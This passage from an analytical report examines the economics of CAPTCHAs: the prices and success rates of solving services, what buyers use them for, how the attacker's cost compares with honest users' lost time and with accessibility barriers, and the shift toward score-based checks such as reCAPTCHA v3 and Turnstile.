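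Even at the 58% success rate, hCaptcha gives a site little protection. The two services that accept hCaptcha orders charge at most $2.99 per thousand, so a customer who also had to pay for failures would spend at most about half a cent per pass.

The response times suggest that solving services now use both people and software. On reCAPTCHA v2, two services typically took between 7 and 11 seconds, which Ousat and colleagues read as a sign of software. Three took between 49 and 64 seconds, more consistent with a human worker or a real browser, and the cheapest took well over a minute and a half. The remaining service took 11 to 14 seconds. It advertised all-human solving when Jin and colleagues tested it, and they found 20 to 40 seconds normal for image challenges, so it has probably since moved at least some of its work to software. Customers place orders the same way in every case and don't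 need to know whether a person or software solves the CAPTCHA.

These results come from quiet test pages, and a company under attack could use stricter settings. The services also did much worse against reCAPTCHA v3, which scores the visit and sets no challenge. But the price of solving visible challenges has hardly changed. In 2010, the usual rate for distorted text was $1 to $2 per thousand. Nguyen and colleagues later found rates of $1 to $4 for the newer kinds. The switch from distorted text to image grids and sliding puzzles had therefore added at most a fraction of a cent to the attacker's cost per pass.

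### What the buyers want

Nguyen and colleagues studied what customers do with the solutions, which a price list doesn't show, by running simulated workers at two services. A service now has to tell its workers' software which page each challenge comes from, so the researchers could record the page behind every job. They altered each request so that it would fail, to avoid helping the attackers. Over 92 days between March and August 2023, they logged 425,257 requests aimed at 1,417 sites.

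Three of the researchers then worked out what the customers probably wanted, excluding targets with fewer than five requests. The table breaks down the remaining 419,648 requests.

| Purpose | Requests | Share | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam and scams | 327,242 | 78% | Bulk accounts on social networks, games and dating sites |
| Abuse | 66,549 | 16% | Pirated downloads, repeated free trials, visa and driving-test appointments |
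| Gray or benign | 9,892 | 2% | Copying public court and tax records, developers testing their own sites |
| Fraud | 8,084 | 2% | Ticket scalping, inflated streaming counts, gift-card theft |
| Not classified | 7,881 | 2% | |

Fake social media accounts dominate the list. Twitter alone accounted for more than half of all requests (the paper gives the count as both 222,679 and 255,480). In 2010, Microsoft's CAPTCHAs were the most common at the two worker sites that Motoyama and colleagues joined. Email accounts, the classic target, made up only about 2% of the requests in 2023.

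The exact shares may not hold for the whole market. The sample covers two services that use human workers, so it leaves out attackers who buy or build software. A few large customers could also have skewed the sample. The service owner whom Motoyama and colleagues interviewed said five to ten of his thousands of customers generated 75% of his service's traffic.

The smaller categories matter more than their size suggests, because a solution costs about the same whatever the CAPTCHA protects. On June 22, 2023, just as sales opened, the researchers recorded about 90 requests for the Brazilian seller of Taylor Swift tickets. They also recorded 21 requests for websites where people claim money from class-action settlements, all shortly before the claim deadlines. Even at $4 per thousand, those 21 solutions would have cost less than nine cents. Nobody knows whether the claims succeeded, but the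 price of a solution, which takes a noticeable part of a spammer's profit on a fake account, is negligible for a fraudulent claimant.

### The size of the trade

*Demystifying the Underground Ecosystem of Account Registration Bots* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2022) puts the whole cost of opening fake accounts at $4.8 million to $128.1 million a year. That includes CAPTCHA solving, phone numbers that can receive a confirmation code, and proxy services that hide where a visit comes from. Researchers usually cite this figure for the size of the CAPTCHA-solving market. Ousat and colleagues, for example, quote it as if it covered CAPTCHA solving alone.

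Gao and colleagues counted 310,000 new phone numbers a day at 26 services that rent them out, and estimated that customers open 2.5 accounts with each number. To estimate the size of the market, they multiplied the resulting 775,000 accounts a day by a cost of 1.7 to 45 cents per account. CAPTCHA solving makes up 0.15 to 30 cents of that cost, or $0.4 million to $85 million a year. The upper end is hard to believe, since 30 cents per CAPTCHA is 60 times the highest price that Ousat and colleagues found, $5 per thousand. At that price, the CAPTCHAs for all these accounts would cost about $1.4 million a year.

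The true total is probably higher, because this figure counts only sign-ups that use those phone numbers. Arkose Labs' *Newly Discovered Group Offers CAPTCHA-Solving Services to Cybercriminals* reports an estimate that a single seller of solving software and related tools took in at least $1.7 million in 2023. Arkose Labs sells CAPTCHAs, so it has an interest in drawing attention to the threat. The breakdown by Gao and colleagues is more informative than their total. At the lowest prices they found, an attacker who wanted a fake account paid 0.15 cents to get past the CAPTCHA and ten times as much for the phone number.

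## The case for keeping CAPTCHAs as a cost on abuse

People who defend CAPTCHAs on economic grounds accept most of the criticism of CAPTCHAs. Motoyama and colleagues conceded that CAPTCHAs do not prevent automated access, but thought it "short-sighted" to judge a CAPTCHA as a defense in isolation. In their view, a CAPTCHA adds a small cost to every automated sign-up, and it succeeds whenever that cost is more than an attacker can recover.

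### When an attack pays

An attack pays only if the payoff per success is greater than the cost per pass. An attacker whose attempts succeed with probability *p* needs 1/*p* attempts on average to get through once, so:

cost per pass = price per attempt ÷ success rate

At $1 per thousand attempts and an 88% success rate, typical of solving services in 2010, a successful attempt costs about 0.11 cents. If the success rate fell to 44%, it would cost twice as much. A site can therefore raise an attacker's costs by making the cheapest available method more expensive per attempt or more likely to fail.

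Motoyama and colleagues apply this reasoning to email spam. Suppose a CAPTCHA solution costs $0.001 and each spam message brings in $0.00001. A spammer then has to send 100 messages from a new account to pay for the CAPTCHA. Spammers whose accounts don't last that long lose money and should give up, while the others continue at a smaller profit.

This cost may be enough to protect some sites. The paper's example is a blog with a low search ranking, where a spammer's link may not be worth the price of solving the CAPTCHA. On more valuable sites, the CAPTCHA deters all attackers except those efficient enough to profit despite the cost. Motoyama and colleagues saw a sign of this when one solving service got most of its traffic from a handful of customers. That is weak evidence, since a few large customers dominate many markets for other reasons.

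The break-even point of 100 messages is also very uncertain. It drops to 40 with the minimum revenue per message that Chellapilla and colleagues assumed in 2005, and to between four and eight with the revenue they thought many spammers earned. Motoyama and colleagues note in a footnote that their revenue figure came from spam sent directly by infected computers, and that sending spam through webmail accounts could cost over 100 times as much because more of it gets delivered. If the revenue is also 100 times higher, one message earns enough to cover the cost of solving the CAPTCHA.

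### Buying time for other checks

A CAPTCHA also gives a site time to use its secondary defenses, such as phone verification, usage limits and account shutdown. According to Motoyama and colleagues, these defenses only have to take effect before the attacker breaks even.

Suppose a mail provider shuts down every spam account after 50 messages, by which point the account has earned the spammer 0.05 cents. If accounts are free to open, a million of them earn $500, so the spammer will keep opening them. If each account requires a CAPTCHA that costs 0.1 cents to pass, the million accounts cost $1,000 and the spammer loses $500. The provider needs both the shutdowns and the CAPTCHA to stop this spammer.

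The combination depends on the price of solving. At $0.10 per thousand, the lowest price in the 2026 test of solving services, the same million accounts cost $100 and the spammer makes $400. The provider would then have to shut down each account within ten messages. Motoyama and colleagues expected that as solving got cheaper, a site would have to use its secondary defenses more aggressively to keep fraud at the same level.

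Secondary defenses such as phone verification cost more to run than CAPTCHAs and are harder on honest users, some of whom have no phone. Motoyama and colleagues therefore argue that the best time to bring them in is exactly when the attacker would break even. Google was already doing something similar in 2010, asking for confirmation by text message only after a visitor had passed a CAPTCHA and crossed some threshold, such as several sign-ups from one network address. Mike Hearn of Google (2012) wrote in a mailing-list discussion, *registration for youtube, gmail over Tor*, that the company also watched young accounts more closely than established ones.

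In practice, a provider doesn't know what a message is worth to a spammer, and the most efficient spammers break even first. Motoyama and colleagues doubted that site owners had worked out such models carefully. Attackers can also get past limits on new accounts by waiting. Thomas, McCoy and colleagues (2013) studied the market for fake Twitter accounts in *Trafficking Fraudulent Accounts* and found that sellers typically held accounts for about a month before selling them, and advertised the accounts' age as an advantage. One seller's accounts were nearly a year old. Hearn said that aged accounts didn't work at Google, but Twitter had suspended only 8% of the accounts that the researchers bought and left unused. A limit based on what an account has done is harder to wait out than one based on its age.

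### What happened to account prices

If sign-up checks raise attackers' costs, adding them should raise the price of fake accounts. The best-known example is Gmail. Motoyama and colleagues reported that Gmail accounts were typically offered at $8 per thousand before Google began its phone checks, and were hard to find at any price afterward. They called this anecdotal, and by October 2012 Gmail accounts were for sale again, at about twelve times the old price.

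Hearn cited the market as proof that Google's defenses worked, and invited readers to compare the prices of Gmail and Hotmail accounts on a site that sold both. Maxim Kammerer (2012) replied that Gmail accounts on the site cost $100 per thousand with phone verification and $95 without it, and concluded that spammers valued phone verification little.

The $5 gap is how much more buyers would pay for a verified account, but it doesn't measure the effect of phone checks on the whole market. If Google asks for a phone number after a few sign-ups from one IP address, a seller of unverified accounts needs many more IP addresses, so the price of those accounts rises too. Hearn's comparison has a different weakness, since buyers may have preferred Gmail accounts to Hotmail accounts for other reasons.

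The Twitter study measured the effect of one check, email confirmation, more directly. Thomas and colleagues bought 121,027 accounts from 27 sellers over ten months, with Twitter's permission, at a median price of 4 cents each. Accounts with a confirmed email address cost an average of $47 per thousand, about 56% more than the $30 for accounts without one. Email accounts sold for $5 or $6 per thousand, so the requirement seems to have raised the price by more than the email address cost. Some of the gap may come from differences between sellers.

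The study doesn't make this comparison for CAPTCHAs. Twitter showed a CAPTCHA only after repeated registrations from the same IP address, and the sellers had access to thousands of addresses, so only 35% of the accounts had required one. At $1 per thousand solutions, CAPTCHAs cost the sellers an average of 0.035 cents per account, less than 1% of the median account price.

Thomas and colleagues also found that 92% of the sellers' registration attempts failed when Twitter required a CAPTCHA. Sellers could try again after a failure, so this doesn't mean that the CAPTCHA prevented 92% of the fake accounts. They still delivered 90% of the researchers' orders within three days. The low success rate suggests that most sellers used poor software to solve the CAPTCHAs, but the rate was even lower than those known for such software, and the researchers couldn't explain why.

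Failures cost attackers money if each one uses up something they have to buy. Thomas and colleagues suggested that sites block addresses with high failure rates. *Dialing Back Phone Verified Account Abuse*, a later study of the market for Google accounts by Thomas, Iatskiv and colleagues, found that $250 a month bought access to 15,000 to 30,000 addresses, or about 1 to 2 cents per address. Suppose a site permanently blocks an address after five failures. Software that succeeds 7% of the time, the median in the Twitter study, would open one account for roughly every three addresses, at a cost of 2 to 4 cents per account. That would have doubled the cost of many Twitter accounts. But a human service that succeeds 96% of the time could open over 100 accounts before its fifth failure. Punishing failures can therefore drive attackers away from inaccurate software, but it can't raise their costs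 much above the price of human labor, which the study put at $0.70 per thousand solutions.

### The CAPTCHA's share of the cost

The Google study also contains something close to a natural experiment. Partway through, sellers discovered free internet phone services that gave them a phone number for solving a CAPTCHA. By combining these services, they could verify as many as 25 Google accounts per CAPTCHA. The market price of phone-verified accounts fell by 30 to 40%. In January Google blocked numbers from these services and limited other internet phone numbers to one account each, and the price went back up.

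The price moved in the expected direction both times, although other things may have changed in those months. But it followed the cost of phone numbers, and CAPTCHAs were in use throughout. Google showed a CAPTCHA in 56% of the abusive registrations, and the sellers solved them 96% of the time.

*Identity Amortization* (Maleki, Sainz et al., 2026) adds up the cost of a phone-verified account using prices from 2013 and 2014. Per thousand, CAPTCHA solutions cost $0.70, email accounts $5 and phone verification codes $140. Each account therefore cost 14.6 cents, and the CAPTCHA made up less than half a percent of that. The table shows how many messages a spammer would have to send to pay for each item, at $0.00001 per message.

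| Item | Price | Messages needed to pay for it |
|---|---|---|
| CAPTCHA solution, lowest price in 2026 | 0.01 cents | 10 |
| CAPTCHA solution, low price in 2010 | 0.1 cents | 100 |
| CAPTCHA solution, highest price in 2026 | 0.5 cents | 500 |
| Email account, 2013–14 | 0.5 cents | 500 |
| Phone code, 2013–14 | 14 cents | 14,000 |
| Phone code for a US number, 2024–25 | 26 cents | 26,000 |

The cost of passing a phone check varies widely by site. The Jerusalem Post reports that a US number for opening a WhatsApp account costs about $3, while one for X, formerly Twitter, costs 8 cents. Even the number for X costs 16 times as much as the most expensive CAPTCHA solution in the table.

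An attacker doesn't always pay the full price of a phone check for each account, because one number can often verify several. Maleki and colleagues calculate that sharing a SIM card among five accounts lowers the total cost per account from 14.6 cents to between 3.4 and 9 cents. This could explain how some sellers offered verified accounts for 8.5 cents when a single phone code cost 14. A site can prevent this by limiting the number of accounts per phone number. CAPTCHAs have an advantage here because each token works only once, so an attacker has to buy a new solution for every account that requires one.

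These prices suggest that a CAPTCHA adds almost nothing to a spammer's costs on sites that verify everyone's phone number. It matters more on sites that have no other check, or that verify phone numbers only for suspicious sign-ups, because a spammer who avoids phone verification may have little else to pay for.

The advertised price of an account can also understate the effect of later enforcement. With the help of Thomas and colleagues, Twitter suspended 95% of the fake accounts it could trace to the 27 sellers. Prices barely moved, and the sellers were delivering working accounts again within two weeks. But 90% of the accounts the researchers bought immediately after the suspensions were already suspended, as were 54% of those they bought two weeks later. If accounts still cost 4 cents and sellers didn't replace the suspended ones, a working account cost about 40 cents just after the suspensions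 and almost 9 cents two weeks later. Some sellers offered replacements, so buyers may have paid less than this.

### hCaptcha's figures

hCaptcha, which sells one of the main commercial CAPTCHAs, made a similar argument in a February 2026 post, saying that CAPTCHAs remain effective partly because they raise attackers' costs and slow attacks down (hCaptcha, 2026). The company reported that it "regularly" sees total attack volume fall by 70 to 90% after a site installs hCaptcha Enterprise, its paid product for businesses, even on sites that already had other protection.

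hCaptcha sells the product, and the post is marketing. It doesn't say how many sites the figure covers or how the company counted attacks. Companies often buy protection during an unusually bad attack, so some of the drop might have happened anyway. Enterprise also includes invisible checks that work without any puzzle, and the figure doesn't separate their effect from that of the CAPTCHA. A fall in volume may overstate the fall in harm too, since the attackers most likely to leave are the ones who were making the least money.

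The post makes a better argument about residential proxies, which route an attacker's traffic through ordinary home internet connections. An attacker can use millions of home addresses and make only one or two requests from each, so a defense that looks for heavy use of one address won't detect the attack. A challenge shown to every visitor still adds a cost to each request. In the 2013 study, about two-thirds of the fake Twitter accounts avoided the CAPTCHA by coming from fresh addresses, which supports this argument. But showing a challenge to everyone also takes up every honest visitor's time.

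Better evidence on deterrence is hard to get. Researchers can study the attackers who buy solutions and the accounts that reach the market, but neither source includes attackers who calculated that an attack wouldn't be profitable and gave up. To count them, a site would have to turn its CAPTCHA on and off at random and measure the abuse that follows, including what attackers do after they get in.

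### How much a target can be worth

The economic argument implies that a CAPTCHA stops deterring attackers once getting past it is worth more than it costs. The CS 161 textbook puts this limit at $0.10, probably because of a unit error, since the same chapter gives the price of a solution as "$0.10 cents", or a tenth of a cent.

At 2026 prices, the limit is between about 0.01 and 0.5 cents, depending on the service and the kind of CAPTCHA. The limit is closer to ten cents for a sign-up that also requires a phone code.

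The limit applies to the attacker's expected gain from each CAPTCHA solved, which can be much smaller than the value of what the CAPTCHA protects. Suppose a site requires a CAPTCHA for every login attempt, and an attacker is guessing the password to a $10 account. If each guess has a one in 100,000 chance of being right, it is worth 0.01 cents on average, so paying 0.1 cents to solve the CAPTCHA loses money. The CAPTCHA can therefore protect an account worth 100 times the textbook's limit. But if the attacker has a stolen list of passwords and one in 1,000 works, each attempt is worth one cent, and the CAPTCHA no longer makes the attack unprofitable.

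## The case for removing CAPTCHAs: users pay more than attackers

A CAPTCHA that adds a tenth of a cent to an attacker's costs also takes several seconds from each honest visitor who has to solve it. Critics who want sites to drop CAPTCHAs can grant that the added cost deters some spammers. They object that CAPTCHAs burden honest visitors more than they burden spammers.

### How long people take, and how many give up

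In *An Empirical Study & Evaluation of Modern CAPTCHAs* (2023), Searles, Nakatsuka and colleagues had 1,400 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, solve a total of 14,000 CAPTCHAs. In the main study, the half of participants who believed the study was about creating accounts took about 27% longer on average than the half who knew they were there to solve CAPTCHAs. The table shows the range of average times next to other researchers' published results for bots.

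| CAPTCHA | People: seconds | People: accuracy | Bots: seconds | Bots: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| reCAPTCHA checkbox | 3.1–4.9 | 71–85% | 1.4 | 100% |
| Distorted text | 9–15.3 | 50–84% | under 1 | 99.8% |
| reCAPTCHA images | 15–26 | 81% | 17.5 | 85% |
| hCaptcha images | 18–32 | 71–81% | 14.9 | 98% |
| Geetest slider | 28–30 | unknown | 5.3 | 96% |
| Arkose Labs puzzles | 18–42 | unknown | unknown | unknown |

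The bot figures are out of date. They come from separate studies published between 2013 and 2021, and the two for distorted text are for different programs. The table also understates people's accuracy. For the checkbox, 71–85% is the share of people Google let through without an image challenge, and the rest could still pass by solving one. For distorted text, the researchers had no answer key, so they measured how often people who saw the same picture gave the same answer. Agreement rose from 65% to 85% when the researchers ignored capitalization.

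The times are more reliable, and they vary with age. On hCaptcha's hard setting, each extra year of age added about 0.28 seconds, so a 65-year-old would take about 11 seconds longer than a 25-year-old.

Searles and colleagues ran a second study to find out how many people give up. Of the 574 who started, 174 (30%) quit before finishing ten CAPTCHAs. The rate was 38% among those creating accounts and 21% among those who had simply agreed to solve CAPTCHAs. (The paper calls the first group 120% more likely to quit, but that compares the numbers of people who quit, not the rates.)

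A real site usually shows one CAPTCHA, not ten. About 17% of the people creating accounts in the study quit at the first one. Some may have quit because of the form itself, and the study had no group without CAPTCHAs for comparison. They also had little reason to continue, since the accounts were fake and the pay was $0.75 or $1.50. Doubling the pay halved the number who quit, so a site selling something people badly want would probably lose fewer users.

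People who completed the main study rated the Geetest slider the second most enjoyable of nine kinds of CAPTCHA, even though it took them almost half a minute. But in the second study, 46 of the 174 people who quit did so at the slider, more than at any other CAPTCHA. Ratings from people who finish leave out everyone who quit because of the CAPTCHA.

### 819 million hours

Two of the same researchers and a colleague then measured solving times on a real website. For *Dazed & Confused* (2023), Searles, Prapty and Tsudik added reCAPTCHA v2 to the pages where students at one school of the University of California, Irvine, created accounts and recovered passwords. Over 13 months, 3,625 people solved 9,141 CAPTCHAs and learned about the study only afterward.

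About 80% of visits needed only a click on the checkbox, which took 1.85 seconds on average. The rest also involved images and averaged 10.3 seconds, which brought the overall average to 3.53 seconds. People passed 93% of the image challenges, and only 19 of 9,538 sessions ended in failure. The conditions were favorable, since most of the users were young, many were on the campus network, and the researchers had chosen the easy setting.

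From these times, the researchers estimated that people have spent 819 million hours on reCAPTCHA, worth $6.1 billion at $7.50 an hour. The estimate depends heavily on a figure of 100 million CAPTCHAs a day, which comes from a 2010 web page and appears elsewhere in the paper as a number of daily users. Use has probably grown since 2010, so the true total could be higher. Three-fifths of the hours were spent on the original distorted-text reCAPTCHA. reCAPTCHAv2, the version studied, accounts for 322 million hours over nine years, or $2.4 billion. In the version of the paper published in 2025, *Understanding reCAPTCHAv2 via a Large-Scale Live User Study*, Searles, Prapty and Tsudik concede that an economist would find their analysis "amateurish".

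In the field study, Searles and colleagues also argued that visitors give up their data. They cited earlier research that found Google decided whom to let through the checkbox mainly by checking tracking cookies, small files that let a company recognize a browser. They went further and concluded, on much weaker evidence, that the "true purpose" of reCAPTCHA v2 was to collect cookies and free image labels for profit. They valued the cookies at $888 billion by multiplying 329 billion sessions by $2.70, the estimated lifetime value of one cookie, as if every session created a new one. If the same 100 million people came back every day and kept their cookies, the total would be $270 million.

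Google denied the charge in a statement to The Register, reproduced in a forum post titled *Forget security*. It said that it used the data only to improve reCAPTCHA and did not use visitors' answers to label images. But it had earlier advertised that reCAPTCHA channeled people's effort into annotating images and building datasets for machine learning, as quoted in *Inaccessibility of CAPTCHA* (2021), a draft note from W3C, which develops web standards. Both statements could be true if they describe different periods.

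### Six cents against a fraction of a cent

Suppose a visitor's time is worth $15 an hour and a CAPTCHA takes 15 seconds. The visitor loses about 6 cents' worth of time. An attacker can buy a solution for 0.1 to 0.3 cents, so the visitor loses roughly 20 to 60 times as much as the attacker spends. This is only an illustration, and the ratio depends on how long the CAPTCHA takes.

| Case | Seconds | Visitor's cost at $15 an hour | Multiple of the attacker's cost |
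|---|---|---|---|
| Checkbox only, field study | 1.85 | 0.8 cents | 3–8 |
| Average visit, field study | 3.53 | 1.5 cents | 5–15 |
| Image challenge, field study | 10.3 | 4.3 cents | 14–43 |
| Illustration | 15 | 6.3 cents | 21–63 |
| Cloudflare's estimate | 32 | 13.3 cents | 44–133 |

The 32-second average cited in the W3C note comes from developers at Cloudflare, which sells an alternative to CAPTCHAs. But even in the field study, which had young users and an easy setting, the average visitor paid at least five times as much as an attacker would.

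The comparison leaves out how many CAPTCHAs each side has to solve. An honest visitor usually needs one account, while an attacker has to buy a solution for every account. A spammer who opens a million accounts spends $1,000 to $3,000 on solutions, while a million honest visitors together lose about $62,500 worth of time. Attackers would have to make 20 to 60 sign-ups for every honest one before their total spending matched the value of the time honest visitors lose.

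Even the totals don't show whether the CAPTCHA is worth having, because the site benefits from preventing abuse, not from attackers' spending. If the CAPTCHA stops one fake account for every ten honest sign-ups, honest visitors lose time worth about 63 cents for each fake account stopped. That could be worthwhile, since a spam account that earns its owner a cent may waste much more than that in other people's time. If it stops one fake account for every thousand honest sign-ups, the lost time is worth about $63, which is hard to defend. Without better evidence of how many fake accounts CAPTCHAs stop, nobody knows which figure is closer for a typical site.

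### People the tests lock out

Some people can't pass a CAPTCHA no matter how long they try. Blind people use screen readers, programs that read a page aloud or send it to a braille display. Sites normally attach a written description to each picture for screen readers to use, but describing a CAPTCHA's letters would also give bots the answer. The W3C's accessibility guidelines therefore let a site leave the answer out of the description, as long as it says that the picture is a CAPTCHA and offers a version that uses another sense.

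Distorted-text CAPTCHAs are hard for people with low vision or dyslexia, and for people who don't read the Latin alphabet well. Deaf people can't use audio CAPTCHAs, and people who are both deaf and blind can use neither text nor audio. Sums are a barrier for people with dyscalculia, a learning disability that affects arithmetic. Puzzles that require lining up images can also stop people with motor disabilities, according to the Luxembourg government's *CAPTCHA, when security takes precedence over accessibility* (accessibilite.public.lu, 2025).

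WebAIM's *Screen Reader User Survey #10 Results* covers 1,539 people who responded in December 2023 and January 2024. They ranked CAPTCHAs as the most problematic item on the web, ahead of menus that behave unexpectedly and links that make no sense, according to a summary by the University of Rochester. WebAIM warns that its sample may not represent all screen reader users.

Audio CAPTCHAs are a poor substitute for visual ones. A visitor can look at a picture for as long as necessary but has to replay a recording, often while the screen reader is also speaking. *Moravec's Paradox* (2025) cites a study in which 89 blind participants passed 43% of CAPTCHAs across several types, and another in which blind users passed a popular audio CAPTCHA about 46% of the time.

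Programs do well on the same recordings. In 2017, a system called unCaptcha solved 85% of reCAPTCHA's audio challenges in about five seconds each, with help from Google's own speech recognition. *Aura-CAPTCHA* (2025) cites tests in which a small, publicly available model transcribed spoken digits with 97% accuracy. *Robust CAPTCHA Using Audio Illusions in the Era of Large Language Models* (Ding, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tested seven audio CAPTCHAs that websites use. Two kinds of AI solver passed about 42% and 50% of the time, while people passed 62% of the time on the first try.

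An attacker can choose the audio version of a CAPTCHA, so one that offers both pictures and audio is only as strong as the easier of the two. Making the pictures harder slows sighted visitors without stopping a program that uses the audio version. A provider can prevent this attack by withholding the recording, but then blind visitors can't pass the CAPTCHA. The W3C reported that reCAPTCHA v2 had begun withholding the recording while still showing the audio option on the screen.

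Ding and colleagues propose a better recording, which reduces speech to a few pure tones that people can still understand. All their human testers, including some with visual impairments, passed on the first try, and none of the AI solvers passed. Ding and colleagues did not test a model trained on this kind of speech. Hired workers would also find the recording as easy as any visitor does, so the design would spare honest people some trouble without raising the price attackers pay for human solving.

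### Showing fewer challenges

Defenders of CAPTCHAs reply that a site can limit challenges to suspicious visits. The field study partly supports them, because with the checkbox four in five visitors did not have to solve images, and the average time fell from about 10 seconds to 3.5.

Honest visitors can still lose more than attackers pay when a site challenges only visitors who look suspicious. If the site challenges all attackers but only 5% of honest visitors, for 15 seconds each, the average honest visitor loses 0.3 cents' worth of time, one to three times what an attacker pays. But attackers avoid challenges too. Only 35% of the fake accounts in the Twitter study had required a CAPTCHA, and at that rate the average honest visitor would lose three to nine times what an attacker pays. hCaptcha argues for challenging everyone because attackers can hide behind millions of home IP addresses,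 which would also make it harder for a site to single them out.

CAPTCHAs can burden a few people heavily even when the average burden is low. Searles and colleagues surveyed 200 popular websites and visited each a second time through Tor, which hides a user's IP address, because of anecdotal reports that Tor users get more and harder CAPTCHAs. Sites also have to collect data on everyone to decide who looks suspicious, and the W3C warns that some checks without a visible task expose information people would prefer to keep private.

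The defenders' other reply is that replacements such as phone verification are harder on honest users, who also have to give out their phone number. The W3C nevertheless advises sites to consider two-step verification, such as a code sent to another device, before image CAPTCHAs. Costs help explain this advice. If a visitor takes 30 seconds to receive and type in a code, that time is worth about 12.5 cents, while attackers have paid 14 to 26 cents per code. If attackers used one number for several accounts, however, their cost per account would fall below the visitor's.

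### The ratio of attacker cost to user cost

*Explaining CAPTCHA* (Rijo, 2026) describes the original premise of CAPTCHAs as economic, with a task that takes little effort for a person but a lot of resources for software. By the same test, a good defense of any kind burdens an attacker much more than it burdens an honest user.

A CAPTCHA fails this test once attackers can hire people, because a worker can solve the same puzzle as the visitor and the worker's time costs less. In 2007, advertisements offered workers as much as one cent per solution. A visitor typically spent ten seconds on distorted text, which is worth about 4 cents at $15 an hour. A harder puzzle doesn't help much, because it takes more of the visitor's time as well as the worker's. If software can solve the harder puzzle just as easily, the extra time falls only on the visitor.

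Defenses burden honest people less, relative to attackers, when they restrict something honest people rarely do. For example, a limit on how many messages a new account can send doesn't affect most people. Before adding a CAPTCHA to make such a limit work, a site should check whether a lower limit would be enough without it.

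## The case for scoring visitors instead of testing them

A solving service can supply the answer to a puzzle more easily than it can supply the browser, network address and history of an ordinary visitor. Products such as reCAPTCHA v3 and Cloudflare's Turnstile are based on this reasoning. On this view, the puzzle matters little and a site should weigh evidence about the whole visit.

Some results on puzzle solving already point toward scoring visitors. The program that Plesner and colleagues built could solve reCAPTCHA's image grids, but it stopped getting through after 20 visits from one network address. The AI agents that Song and colleagues tested did much worse once the page checked how they clicked and dragged.

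Scoring also takes less of honest visitors' time. Rijo reports Cloudflare's claim that moving to Turnstile cut its own use of challenges by 91% and the average time in a challenge from 32 seconds to about one. If a visitor's time is worth $15 an hour, that would reduce the cost of each challenge to the visitor from about 13 cents to 0.4 cents.

### How reCAPTCHA v3 works

Google launched reCAPTCHA v3, which never shows a challenge, in October 2018. Its script collects signals while the visitor reads, types and clicks. According to Rijo, some signals describe behavior, such as cursor movements, scrolling and typing rhythm. Others describe the environment, including the browser, device type, network address reputation and any Google cookies. Google keeps secret how it combines them.

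When a visitor does something the site wants to protect, such as logging in, the page requests a score and labels the request with the name of the action. The site's server receives a score from 0.0 (very likely a bot) to 1.0 (very likely legitimate). Google's developer guide, *reCAPTCHA v3*, recommends running the script on ordinary pages as well as on forms, because the system works best when it has data on both honest and abusive behavior on the site.

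Google Cloud's *Interpret assessments for websites* lists 11 possible scores, but a site without a billing account gets only four: 0.1, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.9. Adding an account gives the site the other scores and reason codes, which indicate, for example, that a visit resembled automation or came from a source sending unusually heavy traffic. Google warns that scores from the first seven days may differ from later ones. It explains what the two ends of the scale mean but gives no probabilities for the scores in between, so a site shouldn't read 0.7 as a 70% chance that the visitor is honest.

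The site decides what to do with the score. Google suggests 0.5 as a default threshold and advises sites to act behind the scenes instead of blocking people. A site might ask a low-scoring visitor for a second form of identification at login, and a social network might send such a visitor's comment to a moderator. Used this way, the score mainly determines who faces the secondary defenses. Phone verification is less of a burden on honest users if only a few of them have to do it.

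A site can also lose this protection without noticing. Rijo reports that once a site uses up its free quota, v3 returns a score of 0.9 for every visit.

### Choosing a threshold

Suppose 900 people and 100 bots try to open accounts on a site that receives the four basic scores. The numbers below are invented.

| Score | People | Bots |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 18 | 60 |
| 0.3 | 45 | 20 |
| 0.7 | 180 | 15 |
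| 0.9 | 657 | 5 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the site refuses 63 people and admits 20 bots. Lowering the threshold to 0.2 means it refuses only 18 people but admits 40 bots. At 0.8, it admits only five bots but refuses 243 people, more than a quarter of its honest visitors.

Each increase in the threshold turns away more people per bot stopped than the last. Raising it from 0.2 to 0.5 stops 20 more bots and turns away 45 more people, or about two people per bot. Raising it from 0.5 to 0.8 turns away 12 people for every additional bot it stops. A forum overrun by spam might accept the first increase, but few shops would accept the second.

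A real site doesn't have this table, because it doesn't know which visitors are bots. Google Cloud's *Frequently Asked Questions* recommends judging the scores by what happens later, such as whether someone who logged in with a low score went on to send spam. That only works for visitors the site lets in, so a site that refuses everyone below 0.5 never learns how many of them were honest. This is another reason to ask for more proof instead of blocking.

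### Turnstile's browser checks

Turnstile relies more on testing the browser than on what the provider knows about the visitor. Besides the short computation and the search for quirks of automated browsers, Cloudflare lists tests that check which features the browser supports and look for signs of human behavior. A site can hide Turnstile or let it show a checkbox to riskier visitors. The site's server receives only a pass or fail result, so the site has no threshold to choose.

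Cloudflare says that Turnstile doesn't read what visitors type into forms. Johannes Ullrich, dean of research at the security training institute SANS, chose it for his own site partly because it seemed to raise fewer privacy issues than reCAPTCHA. He didn't expect Turnstile to be unbeatable, but he wanted getting past it to take an attacker more effort than the site's data was worth, which is also the economic argument for CAPTCHAs.

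### How common scoring is

Ousat and colleagues looked for four services on the landing pages of popular websites, using a list from February 2026. They retrieved 350,174 pages and found at least one of the services on 35,786 of them.

| Service | Sites | Share |
|---|---|---|
| reCAPTCHA v3 | 24,073 | 67% |
| reCAPTCHA v2 | 8,908 | 25% |
| Cloudflare Turnstile | 1,642 | 5% |
| hCaptcha | 1,164 | 3% |

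The totals are lower bounds, since many sites use these services only on sign-up or login pages, which the researchers didn't visit. A crawl like this also can't find checks that run entirely on a site's server. *Detecting Bot Detection* (Gundelach, Mühlhauser and Herrmann, 2026) points out this limit for such counts in general.

The 67% may be too high, however. Google encourages sites to run v3 on ordinary pages, while puzzles are usually on the inner pages that the crawl missed. The count also includes sites that load the script but ignore the score. Even so, v3's lead is so wide that it is probably the most common of the four.

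Google has since made reCAPTCHA part of Google Cloud Fraud Defense. According to Zhen, existing customers automatically became Fraud Defense customers in April 2026 and kept their prices and site keys, and reCAPTCHA remains the product's core defense against bots. The Google Cloud overview describes the same sequence of signals, token, score and decision by the site. Ousat and colleagues ran their experiments before the change, and they also conclude that the process they tested is still in place.

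Zhen reports that combining evidence from registration, login and payment has reduced account takeovers by 51% on average. The figure comes from the seller, Google, and the announcement doesn't explain how the company measured it.

### How well scores catch bots

Solving services have trouble with scores. In tests by Ousat and colleagues, the seven services that passed reCAPTCHA v2 every time passed v3 only 23% of the time on average, with the threshold set at 0.5. Three of them never passed v3. This is probably because a token made on a service's own computers carries little of the history that Google uses for the score.

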